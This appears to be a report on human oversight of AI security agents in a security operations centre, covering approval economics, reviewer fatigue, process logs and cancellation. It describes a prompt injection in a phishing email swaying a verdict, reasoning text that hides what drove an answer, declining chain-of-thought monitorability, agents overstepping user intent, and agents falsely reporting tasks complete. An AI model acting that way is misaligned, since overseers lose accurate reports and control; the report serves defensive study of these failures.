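Suppose an agent that proposes to isolate a server is right 90% of the time. Wrongly isolating the server costs $20,000, and the reviewer catches 46% of mistakes. An attack does $50 of damage a minute, the reviewer takes 15 minutes to respond, and the review costs $10. Requiring approval saves an expected 0.1 × 0.46 × $20,000, or $920, by catching mistakes. The expected cost of the delay and the review is 0.9 × $50 × 15 + $10, or $685, so approval is worth requiring.

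If the reviewer takes 30 minutes to respond, the cost rises to $1,360 and approval is no longer worth it. The break-even response time is about 20 minutes.

This calculation leaves out correct actions that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 12% of correct actions, and each rejection costs $5,000 because the attacker stays connected to the server, the added cost is 0.9 × 0.12 × $5,000, or $540. Even the 15-minute approval then costs more than it saves.

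| Case | Benefit | Cost | Worth requiring approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | $920 | $685 | Yes |
| 30-minute wait | $920 | $1,360 | No |
| 15-minute wait, with correct actions wrongly rejected | $920 | $1,225 | No |

If wrong rejections are included, the reviewer would have to respond within about eight minutes. A SOC that can't guarantee that response time at night should probably use a different rule then.

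The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the 46% and 12% come from a phishing trial and may not carry over to decisions about servers. The results also depend heavily on the agent's accuracy. If it were right only 80% of the time, the benefit would double to $1,840 and the cost, including wrong rejections, would fall to $1,090. A SOC therefore needs to know how often its agent is right about each kind of action.

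The formula also assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate. Phishing and ransomware can spread from machine to machine, so an attack may do much more damage in the second 15 minutes than in the first.

Another option is to let the agent act and have someone review the action straight afterwards. Suppose the $20,000 represents four hours of downtime at $5,000 an hour. If the agent wrongly isolates the server and a person checks 15 minutes later, the mistake has already cost $1,250, but the reviewer can still save the other $18,750. The average benefit of this review is about $860, and it costs $550, made up of $10 for the review and $540 for correct isolations that the reviewer wrongly lifts. In this example, reviewing after the action gains about $310 on average, while reviewing before it loses about $305. Later review works only if the harm from a mistake builds gradually, so it would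 help little if disconnecting the server corrupted a database at once.

### Approval in Perception and automatic action in Defender

Perception's agents work in sessions, which record what the agents did, what they recommended and how people responded. According to UNU, customers can require explicit approval before high-impact actions. If an agent proposes isolating a server, the reviewer can read its reasoning and then approve or reject the proposal. The reviewer can also suggest an alternative, such as blocking the server's internet connections while staff continue to use the server. A fourth option is to stop the session, which makes most sense if the agent has misunderstood the whole incident.

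Suggesting an alternative may be the most useful of these options. A reviewer who can only approve or reject must choose between two risks, while a narrower action may contain the attack and do much less harm if the agent is wrong.

An agent's reasoning can help a reviewer spot a mistake, but it can also persuade the reviewer to overlook one. Anthropic's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code, isn't shown the agent's explanations. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this stops the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. A person reviewing a Perception request can't be shielded from the agent's argument, but can open the evidence first.

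UNU's criticism that these controls are documented but not yet tested applies here too. In its assessment, UNU asks whether customers can tailor approval policies and separate duties between people, and how the controls work when an agent is mistaken, manipulated or relying on bad data. TechRepublic suggests using pilots to measure the accuracy of investigations, the share of recommendations that need correcting and the time analysts spend on review. Those measurements would supply *p* and *k* in the formula. To estimate *r*, a customer would also have to plant some wrong proposals.

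Some Microsoft Defender features act without a person's approval. One is vulnerability shielding, which protects a system with a known flaw until the organisation installs a patch. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it as an AI-based feature that selects the narrowest effective protection for each organisation. It is in preview and on by default, and during an active attack it applies controls without waiting for a person. Microsoft says Defender can also isolate compromised devices and disable compromised accounts before a person intervenes.

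Microsoft treats isolating a device as a step for a person to approve in Perception, but lets Defender do it automatically. This can be sensible, since delay can do more harm during an attack. But even if a customer requires approval in Perception, other software may still isolate a device without approval.

Microsoft argues for automatic action on the grounds that attackers are faster than people. Attackers can exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours, while organisations often need days or weeks to install a patch. Microsoft disclosed 1,413 flaws in October 2026. In the formula, faster attacks raise *L*, and if *L* is high enough, no reviewer can respond in time.

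The need for speed is a good reason to skip approval for some actions and a weak one for others. If attackers need hours to exploit a flaw and patches take weeks, there is usually time for a 15-minute approval before a temporary protection is applied. The delay in patching justifies the protection, but doesn't by itself justify applying it without approval. Minutes matter more when an attacker is already moving between machines. But speed also spreads the agent's own mistakes faster, because software that can disable one account in a second can disable 3,000 in under an hour. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic isolation might also provoke one to take a server offline.

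Vulnerability shielding partly addresses these objections because its controls are narrow and temporary, which should keep *C* low. But Microsoft gave no figure in its announcement for how often the controls interfere with legitimate work, so customers can't yet judge whether they are as narrow as intended.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. They then catch fewer of the actions they should reject, so every unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective.

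The best recent data come from coding agents, which ask before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But 62% of users have also reduced the number of prompts they see, by either turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

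Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. An interruption also doesn't show that someone caught a dangerous action, since users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions occurred because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

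Anthropic measured attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the benefit of approval in the server example would be $272, and a reviewer would have to respond in under six minutes even if they never rejected a correct action.

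Anthropic used these results to promote its automated reviewer. The test probably understates how careful people are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't have damaged anything they cared about. The automated reviewer did less well on harder cases. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

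All of this is indirect evidence about SOCs. Programmers usually want to finish their own project and see the prompt as an interruption, while an analyst's job is to look for malicious activity, which could make analysts more careful. But they may also receive approval requests on top of an alert queue that is already too long.

In one simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability falls to 20%. When this reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review.

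An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, a system that sent most routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time once 50 routine actions surrounded it. Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumption about how people tire, and calls for a study with real reviewers. Still, this kind of attack should worry a SOC, because attackers can often create alerts whenever they want.

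### Wording, grouping and scope

Some approval requests give too little information for even an alert reviewer to answer them well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents working with files, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval.

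*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much improved wording can help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file, which a reviewer who sees only the last step can't know.

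The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first version briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and the fourth added a sentence linking those steps to their consequence (for the file, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor). The last column below applies each version's results to the server example, including a 15-minute wait and wrong rejections.

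| What the request shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median decision time | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | About −$160 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | About $0 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | About +$100 |
| Instructions and stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | About +$195 |

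So better information can make an approval worth requiring when a vague request would not. People did better with the stated consequence than with the full log, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Neither version worked well when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than analysts are likely to see, and someone who sees one bad request in a hundred may be less watchful.

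The request "Isolate SRV-041?" gives the reviewer almost no information. A better request would state which service the server runs, how many people use it, what evidence there is of an attack and how to reconnect the server. Software should take these facts from system records where it can, because an agent that has misread the incident will probably describe it wrongly too. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor for this purpose. It detected 89.2% of violations in a test of 120, so reviewers can't rely completely on the stated consequence either.

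Hossain and colleagues left the verdict out of the request so that the reviewer had to make the judgement. A Microsoft Intune agent instead evaluates each request awaiting an administrator's approval and makes a recommendation. This may save time, but if administrators simply follow the recommendations, their approval adds no protection against the agent's mistakes.

Grouping related actions is another way to reduce the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because the plan is dangerous, but they seem to give plans more thought. A security agent could ask once to quarantine 40 copies of a phishing email. It should ask separately about disabling the recipient's account, since a reviewer could easily miss that step at the end of a long list.

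A single approval can cover one action or many. VS Code's *Your first agent session* explains that users of Microsoft's code editor can approve one exact command, any command with the same beginning, or all commands. The approval can last for the session, for the project or indefinitely. A SOC must similarly choose whether to approve isolating one laptop, any laptop during the current incident, or any device at any time. Approval for the whole incident may be a good compromise if it expires when the incident ends.

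Rejections need a clear scope too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent try another route and wasn't sure whether it was still within the limit they had meant to set. A reviewer who rejects a request to isolate a server should be able to say whether the agent may try something else. Claude Code has a cruder safeguard, which stops and asks the user after its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

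Writing rules in advance to avoid repeated requests worked poorly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

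The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants who wrote them blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% among those who reviewed each action. Once Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to be reliable. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, while people without rules approved 40%. The experiment doesn't establish why. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison less secure.

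The "never" rules stopped every action they covered. A SOC should therefore settle as many of its agents' actions as it can with "allow" or "never" rules, and keep "ask" for cases where a reviewer will have the time and information to answer.

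## Checking an answer against the process log

A reviewer can understand what an agent proposes and still approve a mistake if the agent's investigation missed something. Ordinary answers can be wrong for the same reason, and Security Copilot delivers them without an approval step. In both cases, someone has to find out what the tool looked at, and in Security Copilot the process log is the place to start.

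### What the process log shows

The log appears directly under the prompt. According to Microsoft, it shows the steps, the sources of information and how long the answer is taking. The user's process log settings determine what appears, so an analyst who sees no steps should check those settings first.

As Microsoft's *Navigate Security Copilot* explains, an analyst who sees a capability named in the log can look it up in a list of system capabilities, which also shows what else the plugin can do. This helps when the tool has used a capability that only partly fits the question.

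Many answers also include direct links to the data behind them, such as an incident in Sentinel. Microsoft advises people to use both the links and the log to verify an answer. The link is often more useful because it opens the original record instead of the model's description of it. Sessions started in another product's side panel also appear in the analyst's history in the Security Copilot portal, so the analyst can return to them.

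Microsoft's description of the process log doesn't mention the full text of each query, the dates searched or the number of records returned, although some of this may appear for particular plugins. The log also can't list the sources the tool never consulted. The time each step took is little help, because a two-second step may have searched a small table or failed early. A SOC can find out what its analysts will see by running a test question through each plugin it relies on.

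### Tool records, summaries and reasoning text

An AI tool's screen can mix three kinds of text, and they may look much the same.

| Text on the screen | What produces it | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool record, such as "searched sign-in logs, last 24 hours, 6 records" | The software that runs the search | Establishing which search ran and what it returned | It may be incomplete, or the search may have been the wrong one |
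| Summary, such as "no suspicious activity" | A language model, working from the data | Getting the main points quickly | The model may omit or invent details |
| Reasoning text, such as "the location looks normal, so I will check the device next" | A language model, before or between its actions | Finding points to check | It may not describe what led to the answer |

The tool record is the strongest evidence of what the tool did because the software creates an entry when it makes a call. A model can write a convincing sentence about a search that never took place, but doing so doesn't add a search or a result to the record.

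In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI companion they built to investigate alerts at a university SOC. One of its reports named a suspicious web domain that the model had made up. The domain appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, but it looked just like the genuine findings around it, and the analyst discovered the error only by asking where the domain had come from. On two other occasions the companion called a tool incorrectly, once by giving an IP address to a tool that accepts only domain names. Unlike the invented domain, both of these calls produced a visible error.

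Summaries have a worse record. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written without an analyst's help often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When an analyst pins answers to a session's pin board, Security Copilot shortens them and generates an overview of the session. A manager who reads only the pin board is therefore reading a summary of answers that a model had already generated from the data.

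An analyst checking a summary should take the query from the tool record, or from the product that ran it, rather than ask the model which query it used. The model's reply is also generated text, and the model may reconstruct the query instead of copying it.

### Five questions to ask of an answer

An analyst can check an answer by working through these questions in order, since there is little point in debating the conclusion if the query was wrong.

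1. Did the tool consult the right source? A question about sign-ins needs sign-in logs. A threat intelligence report on the payroll email's sender may be accurate and still contain nothing about whether anyone used the employee's password.

2. Did the query match the question? The details to compare are the dates, the account or machine, any filters, and any limit on the number of records. A model can write a query that runs perfectly and searches for the wrong thing. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, saw this at a multinational company, where an early version of their query-writing tool couldn't take in the details of an alert. It filled the gaps with generic or invented values. A search for an invented account name will usually find nothing, and "nothing found" reads like good news.

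3. Did the query return data? An empty result can mean that nothing happened. It can also mean that the search failed, that the organisation doesn't collect those logs, or that the analyst lacks the role needed to read them. One way to tell is to look for an event that certainly occurred, such as the employee's own sign-in on Monday morning. If that is missing, the search has a gap.

4. Does the conclusion follow from the data? A clean reputation for the sender's domain means that nobody has reported it yet, which is normal for a domain an attacker registered yesterday.

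5. What did the tool never check? The log can't answer this directly, so the analyst has to think of what a thorough colleague would have looked at and compare that with the list of steps.

Few SOCs could check the process log for every alert. Checking matters most when the tool reports finding nothing, since nobody else is likely to notice a missed attack.

### Seven days of sign-ins

Suppose the payroll email arrived on a Friday, and the employee followed the link and typed her password into a false sign-in page that afternoon. She reports the email the following Wednesday. On Thursday at 10:00, Ruth asks Security Copilot whether there have been any suspicious sign-ins to the employee's account in the past seven days. The answer comes back:

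"No suspicious activity. All sign-ins came from the user's usual location and a recognised device."

The process log looks fine too. The tool chose the Sentinel plugin, generated a query in KQL and ran it, and every step finished within a few seconds. Ruth opens the query:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(24h)
| where UserPrincipalName == "employee@contoso.com"
| project TimeGenerated, IPAddress, Location, ResultType
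```

The first line names the table of sign-ins, the third selects the employee's account, and the last chooses which columns to display. These are correct. The mistake is in the second line, which limits the search to the past 24 hours, although Ruth asked about seven days.

The query returned six records, the oldest from Wednesday at 10:40. All six come from the usual place and laptop, so the answer is accurate for the day it covers. But the query did not go back far enough to include an attacker's sign-in from another country at 03:12 on Saturday.

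If the attacker had been equally likely to sign in at any time during the week, a 24-hour search would have had a six in seven chance of missing the sign-in. The real chance was probably higher, because the search covered the day furthest from the theft, and people who steal passwords have reason to use them before someone changes them.

Ruth could have found the gap without knowing any KQL. The employee works Monday to Friday, so a week of her sign-ins should include records from several days, but these covered only Wednesday and Thursday. The dates of the oldest and newest records are a good first check because they take a few seconds to read and don't depend on the model's description of what it did.

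It is hard to know why a model would use a 24-hour range, but it may have copied the range from an example. Hahn and colleagues found that a security vendor's AI query builder could produce only queries similar to the examples in online documentation, and short time ranges are common in examples.

A seven-day search of the same table would still miss the sign-ins that an app makes in the background on a user's behalf after the user has signed in, because Microsoft stores those in a separate table. An attacker who has already got into the account might appear mainly in that second table. The fifth question is useful here because neither the query nor its results would show Ruth that the other table exists.

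She now knows that the answer covers one day instead of seven, and she can correct the prompt. She could not have learned this from the top level of the log, which would have shown the same plugin and the same finished steps for a correct search.

### What other products record

Security Copilot's agents have their own display, the node map, which diagrams the steps in a run. According to Microsoft, each node shows the title of the skill the agent used, whether the step finished, how long it took and when it ran. The map does not describe the actions in detail. Microsoft tells users to read the titles carefully and infer each step's purpose from the agent's overall task.

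A reader can't tell from the title UserPeers, one of Microsoft's examples, whether the step compares a user's behaviour with that of colleagues or just fetches a list of the colleagues. For the employee's account, a node that searched one day of sign-ins would look the same as one that searched seven, except perhaps for the duration. Microsoft wrote this description for the public preview, so the display may have improved since, but anyone who relies on a node map should check that they can open the underlying queries from it.

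Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's agents, gives a fuller record. It groups activity into sessions, each with the event that started it, the agent's actions or tool calls, a status and an AI-generated summary. A session can also include an explanation of the agent's reasoning, called a "thought process". Someone in a hurry will probably read the summary, which is weaker evidence than the list of tool calls next to it.

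That list may also omit some of the agent's actions. Microsoft tells users who can't see a trigger or an action to ask the agent's developer whether it is logged correctly. A conversation in Teams also becomes a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so an analyst who takes a longer break may need to read two sessions to follow one investigation. Ordinary users see only their own interactions with an agent. The agent manager, a person the organisation appoints, sees everyone's interactions and may be the only person in Teams who can check what the agent did overnight.

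Google's equivalent of the Triage Agent works inside its security product, Google Security Operations. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says that the agent carries out an investigation plan, running and refining searches, and then gives a verdict with its findings and reasoning. Analysts also get a timeline of each step and references to the sources, according to the preview announcement, Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps alert triage and investigation*. This is closer to what Ruth needed than a list of step titles. But because the agent changes its searches as it goes, a careful reader would want to match each finding to the search that produced it.

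The search and security company Elastic lets customers choose how much detail to record. Its Agent Builder automatically records each call to a model or a tool, with the timing and status, but stores the inputs and outputs of tool calls only if the customer opts in. Without that content, an investigator could establish that an agent ran a search at 10:02, but not which account or dates it searched. Some organisations will have good reason to leave the content out, since prompts and results can contain personal data, but they will lose the part of the record that would have exposed Ruth's 24-hour query.

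### Why written reasoning may not explain the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. If a security tool displays this text, there are two problems with treating it as the best possible view of how the tool reached a verdict.

A security product built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may show customers a summary of the model's reasoning, under a label such as "thought process", instead of the original text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how much control AI companies give their customers, reviewed the companies' documentation in May 2026. It lists OpenAI as providing summaries of its models' reasoning and withholding the original. Anthropic could provide the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and its settings, and some of its most capable models left the reasoning out by default.

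The second problem remains even if the customer sees every word. A model produces text through a very large number of internal calculations, and the text shows only part of what happens in them. The written reasoning affects the answer, because the model uses it as input for the text that follows, but other factors can also affect the answer without appearing in the text.

Training doesn't correct this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which argues for using reasoning text in safety checks, explains that developers typically reward the final answer rather than the reasoning, so the reasoning changes only insofar as it leads to better answers. The paper describes this as an advantage, because a model may write things in its reasoning that training discourages it from putting in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. But it also means that training doesn't reward the model for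 giving a complete account of why it answered as it did.

Suppose a prompt injection in the payroll email, "The IT department has verified this sender", sways the model towards judging the email harmless. The model's written reasoning might include only that the domain has a clean reputation and the attachment contains no known malware. An analyst could confirm both points without learning that the attacker's sentence had influenced the verdict.

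Reasoning text is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more about its behaviour than its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage may be fragile. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly judged that existing methods of overseeing AI largely worked, but depended on features of current models, including reasoning in text, that might not last.

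Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were already declining, and faster than AISI had expected. One of the institute's pre-release tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve would take the same student about six minutes.

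The result is about maths problems, but it also matters to anyone reading a verdict on a sign-in. Deciding whether a sign-in from an unfamiliar country looks suspicious is probably easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If so, a capable model can reach a verdict without writing any reasoning, and the reasoning it displays could be a justification for a verdict it had already reached internally.

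In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude that written reasoning will become a less reliable way to monitor models as the models become more capable. They studied two indirect measures, which they call imperfect: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text in the first stage of training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Later training, in which a model learns from rewards or from other models' text, could increase its control over its reasoning.

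It makes sense for an analyst to use reasoning text as a list of things to check. For example, the analyst can look up the registration date to check a claim that the sender's domain is three days old. If the text describes a check of seven days of sign-ins but the tool record shows 24 hours, the record is right.

### What analysts checked in working SOCs

Before the current generation of AI companions, Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied an explainable-AI tool, which gives reasons for its output, after it was deployed to security analysts. According to Hahn and colleagues' summary of the study, the analysts made limited use of the tool, and it did not improve their accuracy.

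The university study by Banstola and colleagues is more encouraging about use. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the SOC for about 14 months and used what they learned to build the companion. For each ticket (the SOC's file on an alert), it collected evidence and drafted a report, but it could not change the SOC's systems. Six experienced analysts then used it voluntarily, and the researchers compared its drafts on 108 tickets with the analysts' final reports.

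At first the analysts hardly used the companion. It gave them its search results as text, and they didn't want to rely on the text even when it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand, which defeated the companion's purpose. When the researchers found that analysts normally attached screenshots of the original web pages and search results to their reports, they made the companion's software capture these automatically.

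Before this change, analysts had used the companion on three tickets in more than four weeks. In the following nine weeks, they used it on 105 and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of those. Other things changed over the same period, including the companion's instructions, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. But it makes sense that analysts preferred the screenshots, because separate software took them from the source, whereas the language model wrote the text and could have invented it.

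A genuine screenshot can still be irrelevant. One alert linked to a page about a piece of malware to explain why the detection rule existed. The companion looked up the malware and then reported it as though it had been found on the computer in question, although no evidence connected the two. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine but proved nothing about the computer. The analyst rejected the companion's verdict and closed the ticket as harmless.

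Analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91% of reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The disagreements ran mostly in one direction:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Filed as harmless | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts chose a less serious verdict than the companion on 34 tickets and a more serious one on two. They often had good reason to disagree. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as harmless, 15 involved the same kind of alert, about a service that lets people reach their own computers from outside the network. Analysts knew that students at the university commonly used such services, and the companion had no way to look that up.

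The first row is more worrying because analysts did not overturn any of the 38 verdicts of harmless. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts in a SOC are harmless. But if the companion and the analyst had both missed an attack, that ticket would look like the others in the row. No one independently reinvestigated the tickets for the study, so it can't show whether the companion made analysts more or less accurate.

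Analysts rarely questioned the companion. They sent it a follow-up message on 17 of the 108 tickets and asked for raw evidence six times. Most either accepted a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. On 26 tickets they deleted the companion's statement that it was uncertain, so later readers would see a firmer conclusion than the companion had given. Sometimes the analyst knew something that justified the deletion, but a reader of the report couldn't tell when.

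Banstola and colleagues argue that the analysts' changes, and their discovery of the invented domain, ease the concern that people will trust AI too much. One discovery is weak evidence for that. The analysts were also among the SOC's more experienced, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. They were using an experimental tool that management had not officially approved, which the researchers acknowledge would make people more careful.

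At the multinational company, Hahn and colleagues added a separate box for log data to their query tool and used examples from the analysts' own work, after which analysts used the tool more often. The researchers also told a companion tool, which writes reports on the causes of incidents, to put "Not available in provided data" when a fact was missing. This can show readers what the tool never checked, though a model won't always follow the instruction. The study reports sustained adoption, which doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because a tool can become popular by saving time.

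Some evidence of improved accuracy comes from outside working SOCs. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared two focus groups making security decisions, one with a language model and one without. The model improved accuracy and consistency on routine decisions, but the researchers warn that it can weaken independent reasoning and lead people to rely on it too much. Two exploratory groups are too few to settle the question. A firmer answer requires cases whose correct verdicts researchers already know, as in the phishing trial that produced the 46% catch rate.

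### How the wording of an explanation affects trust

Two answers based on the same evidence can sound more or less confident. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied the effect of this difference in a simulated SOC. Participants judged a series of alerts, each with an AI tool's recommendation and a short explanation. Some alerts were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, while others were ambiguous or designed to mislead. The researchers recorded each decision, how long it took and whether the person departed from the recommendation. They also occasionally asked participants to explain their thinking.

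Participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, and some gave the tool's tone as a reason for accepting its advice. A run of confident recommendations also led them to accept later ones more readily. Participants who saw a misleading recommendation early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after its advice became correct.

These findings are plausible, but the paper gives little detail for judging how strong they are. It omits the number of participants and how much the wording changed acceptance, and not all the participants were professional analysts. It also reports that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it unclear how only some of them encountered an early mistake. The study is a reason to test wording in a real product, but a SOC can't use it to predict the size of the effect.

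Stating the scope of the search in the answer would help more than making every answer sound less certain. "No suspicious sign-ins among six records from the past 24 hours" is just as short and confident as the answer Ruth received, and she would have noticed the missing six days as soon as she read it. If every answer sounded less certain, people would also doubt the correct ones, and the university analysts often deleted expressions of uncertainty anyway.

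## Cancelling, editing and rerunning a prompt

Ruth knows that Security Copilot searched one day of sign-ins instead of seven, so she needs a better answer. If an agent had already acted on the wrong answer, she would also have to repair the damage, which the buttons for correcting a prompt don't do. The table separates four operations, using the example of an agent that disabled the wrong employee's account.

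| Operation | What it does | What happens to the disabled account |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Stops further work on the request | It stays disabled, though the agent takes no more steps |
| Edit | Changes the instruction | It stays disabled, and the next run follows the new instruction |
| Rerun | Repeats the instruction | The agent may try to disable it again |
| Undo | Reverses an effect | The employee can sign in again |

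Microsoft documents options to cancel, edit, rerun and delete prompts in Security Copilot, but none of them undoes what a prompt has already done. For example, deleting a prompt doesn't re-enable a disabled account, so someone has to re-enable it in the product that holds the account. Some effects can't be undone, such as a warning that 3,000 employees have already read.

Most Security Copilot prompts only read data, so an analyst can cancel or rerun them fairly freely. The analyst needs to be more careful when a plugin or agent can change something.

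### Cancelling before, during and after a tool call

The effect of cancelling a prompt depends on how much of the work is already done. For example, if a user notices that an agent is about to disable the wrong employee's account, cancelling may still prevent the mistake.

If a user cancels a request to close an account before the agent calls the system that holds the accounts, the account should stay open. This works only if the software checks for a cancellation before it starts anything new. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a rule that the software running an agent's tools must not begin any new tool call or request after a stop. Joshi's own software passed a test of this rule but failed the broader checklist item on stopping.

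If a user cancels a prompt while the tool is calling another system to disable an account, the request has already been sent. The cancellation is a separate message, and the other system may disable the account before that message arrives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI tools to other software. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), the receiving system should stop work on a cancelled request, but may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop.

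Under the protocol, the AI tool should also ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. That makes sense for a question, but if the request was to disable an account, the tool could receive confirmation that the account is disabled and never show it to Ruth. Microsoft's prompting instructions don't explain what Security Copilot does about plugin requests it has already sent, so an owner would have to test this with each plugin that can change something.

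If she cancels after the call, the account is already disabled, but she can still prevent later steps, such as an email notifying the employee's manager.

Software for building agents differs in how it handles stopping. According to the comparison in *Airlock* (2026), stopping work under way is mostly cooperative, meaning the running software has to detect the request and halt itself. Cancelling a run in LangGraph stops the program doing the work, but a tool call may already have started. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue, and the current message finishes. CrewAI has no stop or cancel function, only limits on time and the number of steps.

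### Why rerunning can perform an action twice

After a cancellation or a lost connection, Ruth may not know whether the action happened. Rerunning the prompt is harmless if repeating the action changes nothing, as when an agent disables an account that is already disabled. Programmers call such actions idempotent. Sending a warning to all staff and opening a ticket are not idempotent. A second password reset may cancel the temporary password the help desk has just read out to the employee.

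A receiving system can prevent duplicates if each request carries an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action. When the same key arrives again, the system returns the original result instead of repeating the action. A rerun must reuse the original key, because the system treats a request with a new key as a new action.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services that included email and ticketing. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once, and the test software then caused failures. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. The same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases when the original request was still on its way, since the check found nothing.

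Li proves that a more capable model can't eliminate duplicate requests by checking more carefully. A lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one takes effect, so an agent that eventually resends lost requests must sometimes resend delayed ones too, unless it knows how long a delay can last.

Waiting helps when the delay is short and predictable. When the delay was 90 seconds, in 99% of cases software that waited two minutes before checking achieved the right result exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of cases, and the average task took about 50 minutes, which is far too slow for a SOC during an attack. Offering a key for every action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

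The agents were also poor at reporting what they had done, and described the task as completed in 90% of the cases with a duplicate. The strongest models made fewer duplicates when they couldn't look the action up (13%) than when they could (about 30%). They usually asked a person if they had no way to check, but otherwise relied on a search that couldn't yet show the delayed request.

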